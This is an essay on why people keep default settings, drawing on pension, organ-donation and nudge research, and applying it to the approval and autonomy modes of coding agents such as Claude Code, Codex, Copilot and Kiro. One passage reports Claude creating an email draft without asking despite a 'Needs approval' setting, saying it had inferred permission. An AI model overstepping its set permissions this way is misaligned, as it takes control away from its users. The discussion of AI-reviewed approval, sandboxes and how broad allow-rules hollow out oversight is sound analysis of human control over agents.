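# How Strongly People Keep Default Settings, and What This Predicts for the Autonomy Settings of AI Agents

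## Defaults and the autonomy settings of AI agents

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. For example, a new phone comes with a ringtone, and some employers enrol staff in a pension plan at a preset contribution rate. People can change these defaults, and many studies have measured how often they do. The same question applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer for someone. An agent comes with an autonomy setting that determines which actions it may take without asking a person, and a developer or employer chooses the default.

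An online shop might offer customers a newsletter at checkout. If the box beside the offer starts empty, the design is opt-in, meaning that people must act to take part. If the box starts ticked, the design is opt-out, and people must act to avoid taking part. The shop could also show "yes" and "no" with neither selected, and require customers to pick one before they can pay. This design, called active choice, has no default. The newsletter is the same in all three designs, and customers can choose either answer with at most one click.

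### What happens when an agent asks

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with other software to call and execute external tools. A tool may be a command line, a file editor, a browser or an email account. The model only produces text, so to run a command it writes a request. An ordinary program around the model checks the request against any saved rules and the current autonomy setting, then runs the action, refuses it, passes it to a second model for review, or stops and prompts the user. If the user approves, the program runs the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

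Even a small job can require several approvals. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, used to handle a request to fix a failing test. It paused for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before rerunning the tests. Actions outside programming can similarly require approval. Before ChatGPT acts through a connected app, OpenAI may show the user a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons to decline the action or allow it once.

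### From approval of every action to none

At the most cautious setting, the agent asks for approval before nearly every action that changes something. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that the company's coding agent at that time required the user's approval by default for every file write and shell command. That setting is still available as Manual mode. Some actions don't need approval even in this mode, including reading files inside the working directory and starting a subagent, a second agent that takes on part of the task, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The next, less restrictive mode also allows file edits and routine file commands without approval, for users who would rather review the changes afterwards.

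An allow-rule removes prompts for one type of action. A user who is tired of approving the same test command can save a rule that lets it run from then on, while other commands still produce a prompt. That rule permits little more than the test, but a rule for any command that starts with "python" permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such broad rules as practically equivalent to allowing every shell command. A developer with a few of them may see hardly any prompts, even in a mode that nominally asks first.

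Under AI-reviewed approval, a second model decides whether an action may run. Products handle doubtful actions differently, so some interrupt the user more often than others. GitHub Copilot runs only the requests that the reviewing model classifies as clearly safe and asks the user about the rest (GitHub, 2026). Kiro's reviewer runs what it judges safe, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks the user when it cannot decide. Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach on its own or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

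Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a narrower version. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its reviewer receives only the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as a command that needs network access. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review itself fails, the action does not run.

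This kind of setting can ask the user very rarely. Giri and Raina report that in a one-week sample from inside Amazon, existing permission rules handled about 70% of Kiro's actions and the reviewing model handled the other 30%. The model passed about 2% of its cases on to the user, or roughly six of every thousand actions overall. The total could be higher if some permission rules also told Kiro to ask.

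Under full auto-approve, neither the user nor the second model reviews the agent's actions. The setting is called "bypassPermissions" in Claude Code, "trust-all-tools" in Kiro and "Allow All" in Copilot; Codex has a flag for it with the alias "--yolo". Anthropic recommends its version only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which limit what a mistake can affect, and OpenAI labels its own "not recommended". A few checks can still apply, such as rules in Claude Code that forbid an action or require a prompt before it.

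Approval and the sandbox are two separate controls, though people often confuse them. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes these limits as under the user's control. Because the two controls are separate, a setting can be strict without prompting the user. With a read-only sandbox and prompts switched off, Codex never asks for approval and cannot change a file. In its "dontAsk" mode, Claude Code refuses almost everything that would otherwise have led to a prompt.

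### One setting, many prompts

A customer who leaves the newsletter box alone may never think about it again, but an ask-first default produces prompts throughout the working day, whether or not the user chose it. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and an Amazon employee quoted by Giri and Raina counted 15 approval requests in one quick test. Each prompt is close to an active choice, because the work stops until the user answers. So people who never consider the setting itself may still have to make many decisions because of it.

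This suggests that people will abandon a default that keeps interrupting them sooner than one that works silently. People tend to leave a silent setting in place through inertia, since nothing reminds them that it exists. A prompt reminds them of the setting and sometimes lets them change it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a shell command in Claude Code's Manual mode can include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode.

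The prediction is hard to test on coding agents, though. A user who switches away from an ask-first setting both stops the interruptions and gives the agent more freedom, so the switch alone does not show which the user wanted. A comparison with a strict setting that never prompts, such as read-only Codex with prompts off, would help. But users would have another reason to abandon that setting, because a read-only agent cannot finish most jobs.

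### Who decides

Developers make the first choice about an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level permissions, which apply one policy to every user of an agent, from user-level permissions, which each user can adjust. Some products offer very few user-level permissions. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controlled, which would leave users with no default to keep or change.

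In a workplace, an administrator may then use managed settings to fix or preselect options for staff. Setting Claude Code's starting mode only preselects it, because terminal sessions begin in that mode but staff can still switch. Disabling auto mode removes the option altogether. GitHub lets enterprise administrators both fix and preselect settings for Copilot. If staff all have the same setting because they cannot select another, that is not evidence of a default effect.

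Claude Code users can pick a mode for one session when they launch it, save one for every session on their machine, or change modes with a keystroke during a task. A project can also carry its own setting, but a project's file cannot put a terminal session into auto mode or full auto-approve. An instruction typed at launch overrides the settings files, which override the developer's built-in default. Among the files, Anthropic ranks a project's or an organisation's value above the user's own.

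Finally, users make some choices at individual prompts. Kiro's approval card lets them allow an action once, deny it once, create an allow rule, or create a deny rule. The first two choices apply to one action, while a rule applies to every later action it covers.

The name of a setting can also mislead. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A researcher who saw only the saved settings would record that user as approving each such action.

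### Starting settings in December 2026

| Product | Setting in a new session | What still reaches the user | AI-reviewed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Actions under an explicit "ask" rule; ordinary prompts after repeated blocks | On |
| OpenAI Codex | Ask for approval, with free action inside the workspace | Requests to leave the workspace or use the internet | Off until the user enables it |
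| GitHub Copilot | Manual approval (inferred) | Requests to run commands, reach file paths or open web addresses | Off until someone selects it |
| Kiro | Approval by the user, unless a rule covers the action | Many commands and file edits | Off until the user turns it on |

Of the four, Claude Code most clearly defaults to acting before asking. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, completing a switch that Anthropic began in August 2026. Manual mode is still the default for non-interactive runs and for sessions with older models that auto mode does not support.

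Codex is harder to classify as act-first or ask-first. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide as of September 2026, advises users to begin most tasks with "Ask for approval". Under that setting, Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the current workspace without asking but asks before going outside it, so a developer whose task stays in one folder may see few prompts. Course slides from UT Austin give the same combination as the default for a new installation. In a folder without version control, the record of changes that lets a programmer undo them, Codex recommends read-only access.

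The entry for Copilot is an inference, because GitHub does not name a built-in starting mode in its October announcement. Users have to select AI review, and a session starts with manual approval whenever the administrator's chosen default is unavailable, so manual approval is probably also the starting mode for users whose administrator has not chosen a default. Kiro's entry is more certain, because Giri and Raina state that AI review is off by default.

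Claude Code's manual mode still has the configuration name "default", which dates from when it was the default mode. New sessions now start in auto mode, so a user who writes "default" into the settings file is choosing manual mode, and a count of sessions labelled "default" counts manual sessions. The command line now also accepts "manual" as a name for the mode, but Anthropic kept the old value for the software that connects to Claude Code.

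### Three measures that people confuse

Different measures can support the claim that people stick with defaults. The default effect is the difference in how often people choose an option when it is the default and when it is not, so measuring it requires two groups or two periods. Retention is the share of people who still have the default setting after a stated time, and it can be measured in a single group. A third measure is the share of sessions or actions that run under a given setting. It weights people by use, so someone who uses the agent ten times as much counts ten times as much.

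Suppose, as an invented example, that a company gives a coding agent to 200 developers and splits them at random. One hundred receive an ask-first setting and the other hundred receive AI-reviewed approval. After 30 days, 60 developers in the first group still have ask-first, and 25 in the second group have switched to it. Retention of the ask-first default is 60%. The default effect is 60 minus 25, or 35 percentage points. The first group's work in the following week looks like this:

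| Setting after 30 days | Developers | Sessions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | 60 | 300 | 6,000 |
| AI-reviewed approval | 40 | 1,200 | 96,000 |
| Share under ask-first | 60% | 20% | 6% |

The developers who switched use the agent more often, and their sessions are longer because fewer prompts interrupt them. The company could truthfully report both that most developers kept the ask-first default and that 94% of the agent's actions in that group ran under a different setting.

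The first two measures can also differ. If 60 developers in the second group had switched to ask-first, the default effect would be zero, but retention in the first group would still be 60%. Those developers would have preferred to approve actions whichever setting they had received. High retention without a comparison group is therefore weak evidence that the default itself affects what people choose.

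Giri and Raina report that, in one week of interactive command-line use, 13.4% of Kiro sessions started in full auto-approve. They also report that Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, and that users approved 97.1% of those requests. The 13.4% is a share of sessions rather than users, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. The 15.8% is not the share of tool calls made under an ask-first setting, since ask-first sessions also include many calls that need no approval. The approval rate measures how users answered the prompts they saw, not whether they kept the setting that produced them.

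Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used full auto-approve or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, while 25% of interactive sessions started in full auto-approve. The 62% includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once and people who use full auto-approve every day. Neither figure measures the share of users who still had their original setting after a month.

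## Theories of why people keep defaults

People keep defaults for different reasons, and the reason affects what would make them switch. Suppose some developers leave a coding agent on its default of asking before it acts. A menu shortcut should make them more likely to switch if they find the setting too much effort to change, and a reminder should do the same if they have never noticed it. Neither would matter much to developers who take the default as expert advice, or who fear blame if they turn the prompts off and the agent then deletes something.

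### The effort of switching

The simplest explanation is that switching takes effort and the gain may not be worth it. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) distinguishes the effort of making a change from the effort of deciding whether to make it. A user can change an agent's autonomy setting in seconds, but may need much longer to learn what each mode permits. It can be sensible to choose a setting once and keep it until something important changes.

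Many people never analyze their options, though. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a 1986 survey of American academics, nearly all of whom knew they could make free yearly changes to how their pension contributions were invested. Only 28% had ever made one, and only a third thought their original choice had been informed.

If people keep defaults only to avoid the effort of switching, that effort must matter more to them than whatever they give up by staying. In American workplace pensions, they can give up a lot of money, because many employers add to what an employee saves. According to Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2019), *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) estimated the average cost of opting out at about $2,000. Among the 60% of workers who had any such cost, the average was above $3,000. Most people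 would fill in a form for less than $2,000, so the figure may reflect a mistake rather than real effort. Which of these it reflects affects whether a default leaves people better off, and the 2015 paper calculated a range of welfare effects under several models of behaviour.

Choukhmane's own estimate, from a model fitted to data from 34 pension plans, is only about $250 for each change. In the model, workers who start late can catch up by saving more afterwards, so they lose less by keeping a default of not saving. Cost estimates based on the same inertia can therefore differ by a factor of eight, depending on how much people lose in the model by keeping the default. The $250 can include the effort of paying attention and finding the best option, as well as the paperwork.

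### Putting the switch off

Present bias could explain why the small effort of switching has a large effect on whether people keep a default. The effort comes today and most of the benefit comes later, so a present-biased person would rather switch tomorrow and often doesn't follow through. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 survey of employees at a large American company in which 68% said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

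A short calculation shows when a person will wait. Let k be the one-time cost of switching and s the cost of keeping the default for a day. Let b, a number below 1, be the weight that the person gives today to anything that happens later. Someone who expects to switch tomorrow compares two plans:

- Switching today costs k.
- Waiting costs s today and k tomorrow, and tomorrow's k feels like only bk.

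The person waits if s + bk is less than k, which is the same as:

**s < (1 − b)k**

The right-hand side is how much less burdensome the task feels when the person postpones it until tomorrow. If the person loses less than that by keeping the default for another day, waiting seems worthwhile.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a user needs 300 seconds to find and understand a setting, and that b is 0.7. The threshold is then 0.3 × 300, or 90 seconds a day. An ask-first default that produces 40 prompts a day, each taking 10 seconds, takes up 400 seconds a day, so the user switches. A silent setting with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of an accident that destroys two hours (7,200 seconds) of work has an expected loss of 7.2 seconds a day, so the user keeps it.

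The user faces the same calculation the next day. Someone who loses 60 seconds a day to a default will put off changing it today, expect to switch tomorrow, and then put it off again. Over 250 working days, they lose more than four hours by delaying a five-minute task.

This endless delay happens only to people who wrongly expect to stop procrastinating tomorrow. Economists call them naive, and call people sophisticated if they know they will be just as tempted then. A sophisticated user who loses 60 seconds a day knows that waiting today may lead to a longer delay. A two-day delay feels like 60 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.7 × 300, or 312 seconds, which is worse than spending 300 now, so this user will delay switching by at most one day. With the silent setting, the same reasoning allows a delay of up to 17 days. In this simple version, present bias can explain a delay of a few weeks, but people who keep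 a costly default for years must also be naive.

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) show that sophisticated people can delay longer when the effort of switching varies from day to day, as when an employee has a free afternoon one day and a deadline the next. In their model, employees switch on the first day when the effort falls below a cutoff, which is higher when the default is worse for them. If the effort is below the cutoff on one day in ten, they switch on the tenth day on average. Even a person without present bias may wait for a convenient day, so delay alone does not prove procrastination.

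The pension records that Carroll and colleagues studied fit this model. Employees contributed nothing until they enrolled, and those who chose a high rate tended to enrol sooner than those who chose a low one. Those who chose high rates presumably lost more by waiting.

The model also implies that a moderately bad default can do more harm than a very bad one. In the example above, a naive user who loses 80 seconds a day never switches and loses over five hours in a year. A user who loses 400 seconds a day spends five minutes switching and then loses no more time. Requiring an active choice avoids this problem because people can't put off the decision. At the firm Carroll and colleagues studied, requiring new employees to choose raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with opt-in, although the firm moved from paper forms to a telephone system at the same time. In an earlier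 version of the paper, they concluded that the case for active choice is even stronger if people are naive about their own procrastination.

### Inattention, advice and loss aversion

Some people keep a default through inattention rather than procrastination. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that participants in an experiment see a list of options, whereas people in daily life may not realise they have a choice. If inattention is the main cause, many people should switch after a reminder or any event that makes the setting visible, such as an unexpected deduction from their salary.

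Some people notice the default and treat it as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects arise partly because the choice of default reveals the policymaker's attitude, which people take as a recommendation. If so, a default should have more influence when people trust whoever chose it, and the part of its influence that comes from implied advice should disappear when they know it was chosen at random.

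*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 American participants, added a group who saw a policy without any default, and this group still made inferences about the policymaker's attitude. It also found that people see a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling is, so some defaults may seem more like advice than others.

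Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If people treat the default as their starting point, what they give up by switching will matter more to them than an equal gain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying all the moving costs. Students whose firm was in the older building would pay about 10% more rent to move to the newer one. Those whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it.

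Regret also leads people to keep defaults, because they tend to blame themselves more for a bad outcome after making a change than for an equally bad one after doing nothing. But neither regret nor loss aversion seems to fully explain why people keep defaults. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a preference for the existing option in questions that did not describe gains or losses, including one about the colour of a car.

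Choukhmane tested loss aversion more directly, with records from 86 American firms that had raised a default contribution rate that was already above zero. Participation fell after the increase. Switching costs can explain this, because an employee who would rather save nothing may accept a small deduction but find it worth the effort to opt out of a larger one. Choukhmane argues that loss aversion would have increased participation, as would anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have been given. But Beshears and colleagues report that participation barely differed between defaults of 3% and 6% at a company that had used both.

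### The salary-savings experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations in one experiment. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which gave 949 employees a savings account that took deposits straight from their salaries. A lottery assigned about half of them a default contribution of 5% of salary and the rest a default of 0%. It also determined whether Roshan would match 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved over six months. Employees could choose any rate from 0% to 10% and change it at any time by contacting the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message.

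After two paydays, the shares of employees contributing were:

| Employer's addition | Default of 0% | Default of 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |
| All employees | 28% | 68% | 40 points |

The default raised participation by roughly as much as a 50% addition from the employer, Roshan. It had the smallest effect on employees who were offered the 50% addition, which fits the idea that people leave a default sooner when staying costs them more. Even so, about four in ten of the employees who were offered that addition and had a 0% default did not take it. Just over half of the 949 employees never changed their rate, and most of those who did changed it within the first three weeks.

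Blumenstock and colleagues used the lottery so that employees would not take the default as advice. They told employees that chance would determine the rates, and 75% of respondents to the final survey said they believed the employer's additions were random. If employees had read 5% as a recommendation, many of those who started at 0% should have moved to 5%. Almost none did, and most who began saving chose 10%. So a large default effect can occur without implied advice. The experiment cannot show how much implied advice adds to the effect when an employer picks the default deliberately.

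Changing the rate also took little effort. In a survey during the trial, 87% of employees said they fully understood the account, and over 70% knew they could change their rate by calling human resources. The rest may not have known how easy it was.

To test inattention, Blumenstock and colleagues sent some employees text messages with their current rate and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 switched. Monthly phone surveys about money and the account led 3 of 441 to switch. Everyone also received a text each payday showing how much had gone into savings. The first payday prompted 22 of 943 employees to change their rate, but later paydays prompted only 2.

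Help with the decision had a larger effect. Human resources staff phoned a randomly chosen half of the employees and offered a consultation in which they could change their rate immediately. Most of the 469 employees in this group still kept their rate, but 54 (11.5%) switched. Nearly all of those who switched had asked the caller to work out what they would save at different rates. Employees who already wanted to switch may have been more likely to ask, so the calculation may not have caused all of the changes.

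The evidence on present bias is weaker. Blumenstock and colleagues measured it by having employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees near the most present-biased end of the scale were about 9 percentage points more likely to have kept the default than those near the opposite end, but on its own the measure explained only about 1% of the variation in who kept it. In a second test, 73% of employees accepted a same-day consultation and 79% accepted one a week later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider among present-biased employees, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for a full set of personal characteristics.

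Loss aversion did not fit the results well. If employees saw any cut in take-home pay as a loss, those with a 5% default and no employer contribution should have moved to 0%. Yet 36% of them were still contributing exactly 5%. Blumenstock and colleagues could not rule out a more complicated version of the theory, in which employees grew attached to their new levels of saving and spending as soon as they learned their default.

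"Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior? Experimental Evidence from Afghanistan" concludes that much of the default effect came from present bias combined with the mental effort of comparing savings plans. One employee said he had meant to change his savings rate in each of the six months but had never found time to work out how it would affect his budget. The evidence for mental effort is stronger, because a randomised offer of help led people to switch, while the evidence for present bias is mainly a modest correlation.

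At the end of the trial, Roshan stopped its additions and required every employee to choose whether to continue. Half of the employees who had started at 5% chose to keep saving, compared with 40% of those who had started at 0%. Inertia cannot explain this difference, because everyone had to make a choice. Living with a default had apparently changed what some employees wanted, and those who had started at 5% were also less likely to say they couldn't afford to save.

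### What the explanations predict for AI agents

| Explanation | Under an ask-first default | Under an act-first default |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of switching | Prompts can soon cost more than the switch | The setting costs little time from day to day |
| Procrastination | Ends when the prompts cost more than (1 − b)k a day | Can continue until the expected cost rises |
| Inattention | Every prompt is a reminder | The user may notice nothing until an accident |
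| Default as advice | Users who trust the developer stay | Users who trust the developer stay |
| Loss aversion | Giving up control feels like a loss | Giving up speed feels like a loss |

Theories based on effort, procrastination and inattention all predict that people who use an agent heavily will abandon an ask-first default within days, but that most people will keep an act-first default until something goes wrong. Loss aversion, or taking the default as advice, could lead people to keep either one.

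The asymmetry should depend on how much people use the agent. If each prompt takes 10 seconds, a person reaches the threshold of 90 seconds a day after nine prompts. A person who gives an agent one small task a day might never reach it and could keep the ask-first default for months. The Amazon employee who counted 15 approval requests in one quick test would have passed it during that test.

A prompt can also make switching easier. If the option to turn on auto mode from a Claude Code prompt cuts the time it takes to switch from 300 seconds to 10, the threshold falls from 90 seconds a day to 3, and a single prompt takes longer than that. The Afghan text messages were also reminders, but they led few people to switch. Employees could ignore them without losing time, whereas an agent's prompt delays the work. If the comparison holds, the time that prompts take should affect switching more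 than the reminder they provide.

The example of the silent setting needs a correction before it applies to agents: s should measure how much worse the default is than the available alternative. If a user can choose only between the ask-first and act-first settings, leaving the silent one would save 7.2 seconds a day in expected accidents but add 400 seconds of prompts. That user would keep the silent setting even without present bias, so high retention would reflect a preference. Procrastination matters when a safer setting is nearly as quiet, such as AI-reviewed approval or a tighter sandbox. A user might well prefer one of those to full auto-approve and still never get round to turning it on.

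Users can also spend less time on prompts without leaving the ask-first default. A few broad allow-rules can bring the daily time below the threshold for switching. Habituation can do the same if users approve requests almost without reading them. In the example, forty prompts at 2 seconds each take 80 seconds a day, so the user would keep the setting. A company would then see high retention of the default even though people check very little.

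### What could defeat the asymmetry

An accident might make users abandon an act-first default. Someone who has just lost two hours of work may come to believe that the daily chance of another such loss is 1 in 10, when it is really 1 in 1,000. The expected loss then appears to be 720 seconds a day. Even after subtracting 400 seconds for prompts, this is well above the threshold for switching to ask-first, so the user switches. A user who knew the true chance would switch only if the accident could destroy about 136 hours of work, or 17 eight-hour days. Most coding mistakes would do less damage than that, but deleting a customer database could easily do more.

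Fear of blame might make users keep an ask-first default despite the prompts. If an agent destroys files after an employee has turned off approval, a manager can see that decision and criticise it. An employee who approved the same action at a prompt can say that they followed the standard procedure. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that people in organisations often find it easiest to follow company policy, whether or not it is the best choice, and that managers may keep an earlier decision because reversing it would suggest it was a mistake. Under an act-first default, an employee could blame whoever chose the setting, and so would have less reason to change it.

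Users might also keep a default because they trust the developer's judgement. The Afghan lottery removed this influence, but AI developers choose their defaults deliberately and often explain them. Some Codex users, for example, may accept many interruptions because OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval". An act-first default might influence users even more. Participants in the replication saw a default of not enrolling as close to having no default. If users see a default of asking the same way, they may read more into an act-first default and take it as a sign that the developer considers the agent safe.

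Finally, users may stay with an ask-first default because they can't easily find or use the override. In the worked example, a user who spends 400 seconds a day on prompts switches only if switching takes less than about 1,330 seconds (22 minutes). An employee who must read a security policy and write to an administrator could need longer. A present-biased employee would then keep putting off the request and answering 40 prompts a day, even though the time saved would make up for the effort within a week.

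## Controlled experiments on defaults and their pooled results

A controlled experiment on defaults gives randomly chosen groups the same options and changes only which option takes effect if people do nothing. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave 637 Americans an extra 10 cents and asked whether they would donate it. Half saw "donate" preselected (opt-out) and half saw "do not donate" (opt-in). Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been about equally generous to begin with. In the opt-out group 76% donated, compared with 47% in the opt-in group, a default effect of 29 percentage points.

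Some experiments add a group that must choose without a default, which helps show whether the opt-in or the opt-out default moved people. In Johnson and Goldstein's online organ donation experiment, 79% agreed when there was no default, close to the 82% under opt-out and far above the 42% under opt-in. Most pooled estimates compare only opt-out with opt-in.

### Converting effect sizes into percentage points

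Some experiments measure how many people choose an option, and others measure an amount, such as how much they save. To combine the results, researchers convert each one to a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. For an amount, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. If people save $60 on average under one default and $40 under another, and the standard deviation is $40, then d is 0.5.

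For yes-or-no choices, researchers can use this formula:

**d = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q**

Here p is the share who choose the option when it is the default, q is the share who choose it when it is not, and the angles are in radians. In the donation experiment, p was 76% and q was 47%, so d was about 0.61. In the Afghan savings trial, 68% contributed under one default and 28% under the other, so d was about 0.82.

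The same d can mean different numbers of percentage points, depending on how many people would choose the option under opt-in. For a d of 0.68, the formula gives:

| Share choosing the option under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Default effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 24 points |
| 20% | 52% | 32 points |
| 33% | 66% | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

### The pooled estimate for defaults

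The figure of 0.68 comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of defaults alone. It combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants, more than half of whom were in one trial with German energy customers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 0.83. Adjusting for the similarity between results from the same article gave a d of 0.63.

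In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no choice, the average default effect was 27 percentage points. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the same team, says that people choose the preselected option "27 percent more often", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. A rise from 33% to 60%, for example, is 27 percentage points but a relative increase of about 80%.

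The effects varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies reported in the same article, so the same researchers could get different effects from one study to the next. White and colleagues describe a reversal in a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, in which 52% agreed under opt-out and 75% under opt-in.

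Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in decisions about buying products or services, and some evidence of smaller effects in environmental decisions. They suggest that people may have weaker preferences about purchases than about the environment. Effects did not differ reliably between laboratory and field experiments, or between choices with and without real financial consequences. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), another meta-analysis of defaults alone, also found larger effects in decisions about money than in those about health or the environment.

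### How raters judged endorsement and ease

Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested whether implied advice ("endorsement"), the effort of switching ("ease") and loss aversion ("endowment") could explain the differences between studies. Few of the original studies had recorded what participants thought, so the team trained a graduate student and a research assistant to judge each study's design.

The two raters scored endorsement by estimating how far participants would have seen the default as a favourable recommendation, and ease by estimating how difficult the default was to change. They scored both from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and endowment as either 0 or 1. They agreed moderately well on endorsement and ease, and better on endowment.

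Each extra point for endorsement was associated with a 0.32 increase in d, or about 16 percentage points when roughly half of people choose the option. A rating of 1 for endowment was associated with a 0.31 increase, although this result was weaker in a further check. Ease made no measurable difference.

The endorsement result fits the theory that people treat defaults as advice, but it depends on two people's guesses about what thousands of participants thought. Studies rated high on endorsement may also have differed from the others in ways nobody coded.

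The result for ease is even less informative. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.34 in d to a rise of about 0.24 for each point, so a moderate effect is still possible. Few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with the change in Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box but later needed a notarised statement. The null result therefore doesn't show that placing an agent's autonomy setting deep in a menu would have no effect.

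### The dispute over publication bias

Publication bias arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. Because small experiments can show large effects by luck, this bias can make the average published effect too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of such inflation for defaults. One method suggested that eight results with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised d to 0.80. A second test showed no bias in either direction, but they warn that this test can mislead when effects vary this much.

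Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) suggest in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, that studies of defaults could be missing because researchers already know that defaults work and so may not bother to test them.

The main dispute is about nudges as a whole. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing options or significantly changing financial incentives. Defaults are one kind, and others include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours' energy use. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 450 effects and found an average d of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, it found 0.62. This is close to the estimate by Jachimowicz and colleagues, but the two teams probably used many of the same experiments.

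Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias. In their original analysis, the average effect for all nudges fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.03 if they assumed severe bias, though they saw only partial support for the severe case. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, disagreed and called the bias severe. They combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

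Maier and colleagues did not report a corrected estimate for defaults alone. Their closest estimate is for "structure" nudges, which include defaults as well as changes to the range of options and their consequences. Correction lowered the average effect for this category from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The corrected figures correspond to about 6 and 11 percentage points when roughly half of people choose the option. The uncertainty ranges ran from zero to more than 0.4, and they called the evidence undecided. In another reply to the same meta-analysis, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) named defaults as one of a few exceptions to their scepticism.

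A near-zero average can also hide large effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive, while the models behind the near-zero averages imply that about half of the true effects were negative. These models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which fits the data only if many negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, and the data alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

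Under the model used by Maier and colleagues, Replication Index calculates that the truly positive effects average 0.26. This figure is a poor forecast for a new nudge, because nobody knows beforehand whether its effect will be positive. But it shows that some nudges, possibly including defaults, could work well even if the average across all nudges is near zero.

The category of nudges is also very broad. The largest food effect in the data (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and Joe and colleagues quote one of the researchers as saying that the study involved no nudging at all. According to Replication Index, d was so large because many customers finished the dish and so had identical scores on the study's measure of eating, which made the standard deviation small. For calories eaten in the whole meal, d was about 0.8.

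### Government trials and newer estimates

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of the problem of selective publication by obtaining the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The nudges in 126 of these trials, which covered 23 million people, raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

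People sometimes cite the 1.4-point figure as the real-world effect of nudging, but it leaves out defaults. DellaVigna and Linos explain in their 2020 working paper that they excluded default changes from the main analysis to keep the nudges comparable. The government units had tested only two default changes, both in one trial, because institutional constraints largely ruled out such changes. DellaVigna and Linos expected defaults to have larger effects than the letters and emails that made up most of the trials.

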